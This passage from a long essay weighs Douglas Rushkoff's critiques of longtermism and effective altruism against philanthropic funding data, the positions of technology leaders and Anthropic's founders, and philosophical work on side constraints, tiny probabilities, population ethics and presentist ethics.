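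Rushkoff could still point to the growing share of funding for catastrophic risks, which rose from 20 per cent of the total in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. At Coefficient Giving, AI and biosecurity together made up a quarter of spending in 2017, and catastrophic risks now make up half. But the funder has since promised far more for global health. It has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). It has also pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026), which would help children who are already alive.

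These percentages are rough. Moore sorted the grants with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. He leaves out several organisations that did not report, including an AI safety fund, so the true share for catastrophic risks may be higher. There is also no agreed way to decide who counts as an effective altruist funder, as a commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) objected. That post first reported that the movement's funding was falling, but its author withdrew the claim after readers supplied missing grants.

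Better data would still not show why donors give. One may fund pandemic research out of concern for people in the year 3000 or fear for their own children, and another may buy bed nets to improve a bad reputation. The figures also leave out most of what rich technologists do with their money, such as buying companies, building data centres and paying for rockets. They are good evidence about effective altruists as a group but almost no evidence about Thiel or Jeff Bezos.

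### Which technology leaders are longtermists

Musk is the best-known technology billionaire linked to longtermism. In August 2022 he recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". Earlier that year MacAskill had messaged him about a possible joint purchase of Twitter with Bankman-Fried. Musk also wants to build a city on Mars to protect humanity from extinction. MacAskill shares that longtermist aim but thinks the city is a bad way to pursue it.

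But when Musk led the cost-cutting drive that dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in early 2025, he did not argue that future generations mattered more than its patients. The cuts plainly threatened living people, and he justified them by calling the agency a criminal organisation. GiveWell's funding roughly doubled that year. Moore is unsure how much the aid cuts contributed, but effective altruists were raising money for the kind of work that Musk was helping to end.

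The investor Marc Andreessen opposes longtermism. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas. He argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". Like longtermists, he hopes for a very large future population, with 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets, but he rejects the caution they derive from that hope. His case for speed depends only on the people whom AI might cure in the next few decades.

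Thiel went further in 2025, saying in leaked recordings of his lectures on the Antichrist that the figure would today be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He named as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone and whose institute once counted Thiel as a major donor. In 2022 Rushkoff had named Thiel, along with Musk, as someone who believed that trillions of future people outweigh the living, but by 2025, at least, Thiel was attacking the people who worry most about humanity's survival.

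### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a harder case for defenders of effective altruism, because its founders have real ties to the movement and are building the technology they warn about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged as a student to give a tenth of his income to charity. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, draws on *New York Times* reporting that traces his involvement to 2008. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Amodei debated whether to give $10,000 to fight tuberculosis in adults or to vaccinate African children. His sister and co-founder Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. Both siblings have publicly kept their distance from the movement. Dario said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Daniela called the term outdated in 2025. Torres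 calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public on 19 November 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The pledges would also reduce the founders' power much less than their wealth, because the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each could give away 98 per cent of their shares without losing a say in how to cast those votes.

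In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why someone who fears AI would build it. He argues that many companies can make powerful AI, so the danger depends on how they do it. A careful leading company can show that safety is practical, attract the best staff and push competitors to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that such a company, while gaining influence, also speeds up the whole field.

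This argument resembles the old one for taking a job at an oil company, since it assumes that others will do the work anyway and do it worse. It is just as convenient for whoever wants the job, and outsiders can't easily test it because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. It differs from the argument Rushkoff attributes to technologists because it doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Amodei writes about curing disease, including diseases that had affected his own family, and about reducing risks to everyone.

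The previous section suggested looking for moments when acting on a belief costs the believer money. A possible example came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as ruinous. The delay also came only weeks after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It is some evidence of sincerity, though a longer delay that let a competitor overtake the company would be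 far stronger.

Many people who take AI risk seriously were already unconvinced. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while it races to build self-improving AI, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Rushkoff makes a very similar charge. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

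The signatories have little else in common. They include Torres; the Oxford moral philosopher Jeff McMahan; Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible); and Nate Soares, president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded. Soares and Amodei both believe that AI could end humanity. They disagree about whether having a careful company lead AI development makes this less likely, and estimating the number of future people won't resolve that disagreement. If Soares is right about the danger, someone who gave those future people enormous weight would have even more reason to side with him.

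### Preserving the powerful

Future generations are also missing from Rushkoff's main essay on AI from this period, *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?* (July 2025). It opens with another unnamed technologist, the co-founder of a social media app, who had removed every critical remark about AI from his public comments in case future AIs took revenge. Rushkoff says the man did this because he expected AI to treat him as he and his friends had treated everyone else.

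The title refers to the dumbwaiter at Thomas Jefferson's house. Rushkoff argues that it was there to hide enslaved people from dinner guests, rather than to save those people from climbing the stairs. He thinks AI similarly hides the labour of children who mine cobalt in Congo and women who label data in the Philippines. His ratios, such as six child miners for each mortgage actuary who loses a job, are guesses. But the hidden work is real, and his argument about it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the far future.

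He then turns to uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In 2022 he had compared the billionaires to larvae who expected to grow wings. Now he argues that they want to upload their egos "exactly as they are now", and their dominance with them. He calls this reactionary and compares it to feudalism and the pharaohs. He quotes nobody who wants such a copy, and some transhumanists hope to become quite different from what they are. His political worry is stronger than his claim about the billionaires' psychology. Rulers who could copy themselves would never have to die or hand over power, which is close to the permanent dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill give longtermists a reason to prevent.

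## Rushkoff's 2026 case against sacrificing the present to the future

In 2026 Rushkoff declined an invitation to debate MacAskill, saying he couldn't justify the time and travel. But thinking about the debate led him to write *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism*, published on 30 July. It is his fullest argument against longtermism, and it relies more on moral philosophy than on stories about billionaires.

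Rushkoff's idea of effective altruism had changed since late 2022, when he presented it to Plutopia News Network as an excuse for harmful business. In the July essay he describes it as a moral philosophy that tells us to decide by analysing future impact instead of by our ethics in the moment. This is fairer, and closer to MacAskill's own definition. But he adds that effective altruists want long-term forecasts to guide major giving, which isn't true of GiveWell, since it relies on trials. The new definition also extends his criticism well beyond a few rich donors, to any health ministry that compares two vaccines before buying one.

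### The argument of the July essay

Rushkoff doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Effective altruists judge an act by its projected results.
2. Longtermists include trillions of possible future beings in those results, so the people alive now make up a tiny part of the total.
3. If a future gain can justify cruelty today, a bigger gain can justify worse cruelty. The reasoning has "no limiting principle".
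4. The people who make the projections often profit from them, so a technology executive can conclude that whatever he was already doing is vital to the species.
5. AI companies use this reasoning to excuse lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power. Longtermism is therefore the "philosophical engine of AI acceleration".
6. The only protection is to treat each living person as the "unit of account", and never as an input to a calculation.

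Rushkoff's claim about AI companies has the least support. He quotes Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, as saying that we can only choose between hastening the change and waiting for others to start it. He also says that Sam Altman of OpenAI won deregulation by warning that China would get there first. Both arguments are that somebody else will do it anyway. Neither refers to future generations, and an executive can make either one without caring about them. Some of the most enthusiastic accelerationists reject longtermism outright.

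Rushkoff concedes that MacAskill "isn't nearly as simplistic as his followers" and that technologists have "adopted and distorted" effective altruism. He also grants that some great social reformers turned to mathematics to overcome their own prejudices. These concessions matter more than he seems to realise, because if technologists distorted the idea, the original may contain the limits he says are missing. He would have to look for them in what MacAskill and his colleagues wrote.

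To illustrate the missing limit, he asks whether we should let one child die of thirst today if the data centre using her drinking water could save ten children from thirst tomorrow. Someone who compared only expected lives would say yes whenever the chance of success was above one in ten. If the data centre could instead save the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate, the chance would only have to exceed one in 10¹⁶. Nobody can tell a chance that small from no chance at all, so an executive could claim it for almost any project. Rushkoff's point is correct as a criticism of using expected value on its own.

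### Whether longtermists accept limits

Many moral philosophers believe in side constraints, which are rules against doing certain things to a person even to bring about a better result. The usual example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Killing the patient would leave more people alive, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. A constraint against killing would also protect the child in Rushkoff's example.

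Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about duty to cases where the action would violate no serious constraint. They ask whether the French Revolution, if it had good long-run effects, would justify the guillotine. They answer no, because constraints this serious may be absolute, or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. The data centre's owner could likewise find other water or install a cooling system that needs less.

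It is unclear how firm these limits are. According to the abstract of *Staking our future*, Greaves and MacAskill once used a looser principle, that constraints "tend to be insignificant in comparison" when the stakes are high. That is very nearly what Rushkoff accuses longtermists of believing. They later narrowed the principle, but *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that moderate believers in constraints let even the most serious ones give way when enough is at stake, as it always is with 10¹⁶ lives in the balance. Greaves and MacAskill also let high stakes override minor constraints, without saying which constraints count as minor. Most of the harms on Rushkoff's list, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, are much less severe than the guillotine, and the limits on those harms are unclear.

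Another of their safeguards would not help the child. They prove that a version of their argument still works after they remove every option that does net harm in the near term. But in a net total, one person's gain can cancel another's loss, so the data centre, which kills one child and saves ten the next day, would remain an option.

MacAskill has written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the sake of the best outcome. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes this and doubts that he believes it in so simple a form, because any philosopher can quickly think of counterexamples. After FTX's collapse, MacAskill said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. A writer for the Prindle Institute asks what in effective altruism forbids breaking a moral rule if the evidence shows that doing so would do the most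 good. Nothing in MacAskill's definition does, so the limit has to come from the rest of a person's morality.

Ord is more worried about maximising itself. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, that it is dangerous to pursue any single goal fanatically, because doing so sacrifices whatever the goal leaves out. He also argued that even utilitarians have strong reasons to value integrity. These arguments give Rushkoff's executive reason to hold back, but they depend partly on results, so they don't amount to an outright ban. Rushkoff still writes as if none of the three philosophers had considered limits, although all of them have.

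The water example also differs from most of the choices effective altruists write about. Running a data centre on a child's drinking water takes something from her. A donor who gives $100 to pandemic research instead of bed nets leaves some child without a net, but takes nothing that was hers. Most people think it is worse to kill than to fail to rescue. On that view, Rushkoff's objection hardly applies to a donor choosing between charities, though it does apply to a company that drains a town's wells.

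Effective altruists can't rely too heavily on this distinction, though. The philosopher Peter Singer inspired the movement by arguing that people do something seriously wrong when they could easily prevent deaths by giving but don't. If failing to help is that serious, a donor needs a good reason to pass over a child in order to reduce extinction risk by a minute amount.

Some philosophers refuse to add up small benefits across many people, and instead compare claims one person at a time. On this view, a child who will die without a bed net has a stronger claim than any of the trillions of people whose prospects would each improve imperceptibly. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with such views, and that longtermists should argue against them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these views rule out too much. A Briton who enlisted in the Second World War gave each other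 person only a tiny expected benefit, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote, however, that nobody in their examples passes up a chance to save many identified people. Rushkoff never mentions this debate, although it is the closest academic philosophers come to his claim that a person is never an input to a calculation.

### Tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

A donor who backs a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future breaks no side constraint, so side constraints don't determine whether the bet is sensible. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the odds are not absurd for society as a whole. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Cycling 35 miles carries a risk of about one in a million, and wearing a helmet to guard against it isn't considered fanatical. The comparison fails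 for a single donor. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they know of hardly any everyday decisions based on odds that small.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that refusing such bets has strange consequences. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, and someone repeatedly offers you a trade that cuts your chance of success by 1 per cent but multiplies the number saved by ten. Each trade seems worth taking, but after about 2,750 of them you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an absurdly large number of people. To avoid this, you must refuse at some point. If you would refuse however many more people the trade could save, you are letting a 1 per cent drop in your chances outweigh any gain, an attitude the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call "timid". Neither option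 is attractive, and Greaves and MacAskill say the research is too young to settle the matter.

David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Barrett, questions the size of the expected benefit instead. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he objects that Bostrom's calculation concerns the risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must average less than about 1 in 540,000 per century. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six.

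Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent in every century and that a billion people live at a time. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect five centuries of life, counting this one, or five billion lives of a hundred years. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 50 expected lives, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's calculation. In this model, eliminating this century's risk adds only one expected century of human life, whatever the level of constant risk. Thorstad also objects that longtermists assume future people will fill all the room available to them, although birth rates are falling in many countries.

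Longtermists usually reply that the danger won't stay constant. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that we live in an unusually risky period and could reach a state where existential risk is low and stays low. If he is right, the long future counts in the calculation again. But even an expected future of a million years requires the risk to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century, about 1,700 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a drop.

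Estimates of what money can achieve are no more certain. In the most cautious case that Greaves and MacAskill consider, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives. They calculate that if the risk of catastrophe were only 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk, $100 would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. They call those inputs unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. In *Against longtermism*, Masrani complains that one could defund any charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers". This version of Rushkoff's complaint is stronger than his own because it applies even if the person doing the fiddling is neither rich nor insincere.

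### Parfit and Williams

Rushkoff writes that effective altruists reinvented utilitarianism without encountering its critics, and that they "don't know from Derek Parfit". He is wrong about Parfit. Parfit helped supervise Ord's doctorate at Oxford and joined Giving What We Can, which Ord founded for people who pledge a tenth of their income. Bostrom also borrowed Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. Even Alice Crary, who wants the whole movement discredited, traces the idea of population ethics to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023).

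Rushkoff is right that Parfit agonised over the problem he named the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit showed that if we simply add up wellbeing, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living comes out better than a smaller one whose members flourish. He spent decades trying to avoid this result. A critic could accuse longtermists of learning the problem from him and pressing on regardless, rather than of being ignorant of it.

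Bernard Williams, the other philosopher Rushkoff names, would have been more useful to his argument. Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he hates. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George himself making the weapons, against everything he cares about. Rushkoff could have made this objection to Mechanize, or to anyone who builds a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would build it worse. Instead, he quotes a general remark by Williams about ethical experience.

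### An ethics of the present

Rushkoff instead proposes presentist ethics, which judges acts by how we treat the people in front of us. His model is Albert Camus, who broke with Jean-Paul Sartre in 1952 after Sartre's journal attacked Camus's book *The Rebel*. As Rushkoff tells it, Sartre and the Marxists thought living people were acceptable casualties on the way to a better society, because history was heading for communism anyway, and Camus disagreed.

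This simplifies both men. Sartre told Camus that he too found the Soviet labour camps inadmissible, but objected just as much to how the anti-communist press used them. Camus did not reject all political violence. In *The Rebel* he admires Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian revolutionary who held back from bombing a grand duke's carriage in 1905 because there were children in it, and killed the grand duke two days later. Camus was defending a limit on what rebels may do for the sake of the future, which is close to a side constraint, and a longtermist could accept it.

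Rushkoff also draws on Martin Buber's distinction between I-It relations, in which we treat a person as an object to use or measure, and I-Thou relations, in which we meet the whole person without an agenda. Rushkoff classes effective altruism as I-It, along with capitalism and sexual exploitation. He borrows Emmanuel Levinas's idea that morality begins when we look into another person's face and, before calculating anything, feel bound not to harm or abandon them.

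Buber and Levinas both help explain what a donor loses by thinking of people only as numbers. But Buber also wrote that nobody can live without I-It relations, and Levinas accepted that once a third person appears we have to compare people's claims. He thought justice began there. A nurse with one dose of medicine and two patients, for example, is face to face with both and still has to compare their claims. Rushkoff also draws on Spinoza, which is odd because Spinoza wrote in the *Ethics* that under the guidance of reason we prefer a greater good in the future to a lesser one now.

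Near the end of the July essay, Rushkoff asks what would follow if right conduct in the moment also led to the best long-term results. He says he is "just 'what-iffing'", but suggests that society may work like a fractal, a shape whose smallest parts resemble the whole, so that cruel means could never produce a just world. If this were true, he and MacAskill would have nothing to argue about, because the kind act and the far-sighted act would always be the same. Rushkoff offers no evidence for this prediction beyond the comparison, and his own essay contains a counterexample. Saving people under quarantine could let an epidemic escape, so compassion for the person in front of you may kill strangers.

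### Activists and people not yet born

On 1 September Rushkoff made the same charge against activists. In *Embracing Apocalypse* he recalls cancelling a talk to a group of activists about averting the apocalypse so that he could sit with a dying relative. At first he resented being in a hospital room when he could have been working on the world's crises. Then he took her hand, felt that she was drawing on his presence, and came to see himself as an "agent of care" instead of an agent of change. He now urges readers to treat civilisation as a dying patient and look after one another while it fails.

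Rushkoff concludes from this that strategy can be a way of avoiding grief. He says activists look away from a suffering neighbour because they have a plan to save a million hypothetical people tomorrow. He calls this the "activists bypass", and considers it "just another version of 'effective altruism'" unless they check the plan against how they treat people in the moment. He doesn't condemn activism itself, and he thanks those who do it. But used this way, "effective altruism" covers almost anyone with a plan. The hospital story is also weak support for his general lesson. Nobody could save his relative, and he had found another speaker for the conference, so the activists lost little when he stayed with her. The story doesn't address the harder case, where leaving would save somebody.

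Rushkoff has also moved closer to people he criticises. In *The Intentional Collapse*, he faults the wealthiest for treating climate change as inevitable and not believing in "the possibility of remediation". In September he writes that he has accepted the inevitability of collapse. He could fairly answer that the rich respond by leaving, while he stays to help. But he also hopes that enough care might avert some of the disasters, which is a reason to care about results.

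Three weeks later, in *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop*, Rushkoff (2026) accuses the Trump administration of "robbing the wealth of generations to come". He had earlier asked people to fly less for the sake of the climate. These positions raise the question of whether presentist ethics can explain why it is wrong to harm people who don't exist yet. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born. A factory owner may treat every worker and neighbour with compassion and still help to flood a city in 2200, harming people the owner could never meet.

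Rushkoff could say that warming already hurts living people, which is true but leaves out most of the damage. He could extend his concern to future people, but then he has to explain why their number doesn't matter. His best option is probably to argue that we may not injure future people for our own convenience, but need not maximise their number. This would let him condemn pollution without accepting Bostrom's calculation.

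Even that faces Parfit's non-identity problem. A serious climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and so, after a few generations, who exists. The people living in a hotter 2200 would never have been born under the better policy, so it is hard to say that our emissions made them worse off. Many philosophers conclude that we must sometimes compare outcomes without identifying a particular victim. Rushkoff rules out such comparisons when he writes that there is "no humanity in the abstract".

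### Crary and Kessler

Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, has little patience with the puzzle or with population ethics in general. She argues that such problems arise only for people who try to view all wellbeing from no particular standpoint, and that we should dissolve them rather than solve them. She agrees with much of what Rushkoff says. She finds "frighteningly few safeguards" against extreme means in longtermism. In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026), she called longtermists' moral logic their "gift to AI leaders" because it makes building powerful AI seem more important than the harm AI does now.

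Crary calls the usual complaint, that longtermists indulge their donors' fantasies and ignore where the money came from, "correct as far as it goes" and "desperately incomplete". Rushkoff has made that complaint since 2022. Crary thinks the fault is in the method, so longtermism would be harmful even if every donor were sincere and had made their money honestly. She argues that someone who measures wellbeing in the abstract can't recognise injustices that depend on history, such as climate change falling hardest on Indigenous peoples, and so favours charity that leaves the economy as it is.

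Crary's criticism also applies to Rushkoff's remedy, because you can't see a colonial land seizure or a supply chain by looking into your neighbour's face. She puts her hope in social movements that fight for structural change, but Rushkoff, in his September essay, warns the people in those movements about strategy. Her case is weakest where she treats moderate and strong longtermism as one target, since a moderate longtermist can fund the movements she supports. The longtermist philosophers Greaves and Tarsney say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

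Kessler's *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (2024), published in the *International Journal of Communication*, comes closer to Rushkoff's main accusation. Kessler argues that by giving the future so much weight, longtermists "radically" diminish the value of people alive today, though in fact only their share of the total shrinks. But Kessler has evidence that Rushkoff lacks, from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Beckstead, who later ran FTX's Future Fund. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer workers innovate and produce more. Crary reports that he has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put the worse-off first. The original passage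 still shows how a longtermist who starts from the equal worth of all people can end up ranking the living by their usefulness to the future.

Rushkoff writes that "the past is memory" and that all we have is the present. Kessler's remedy is the opposite. He wants scholars to recover the histories that longtermists leave out, and suggests starting with the Codrington Plantation in Barbados, where enslaved people produced wealth that went to All Souls College, Oxford.
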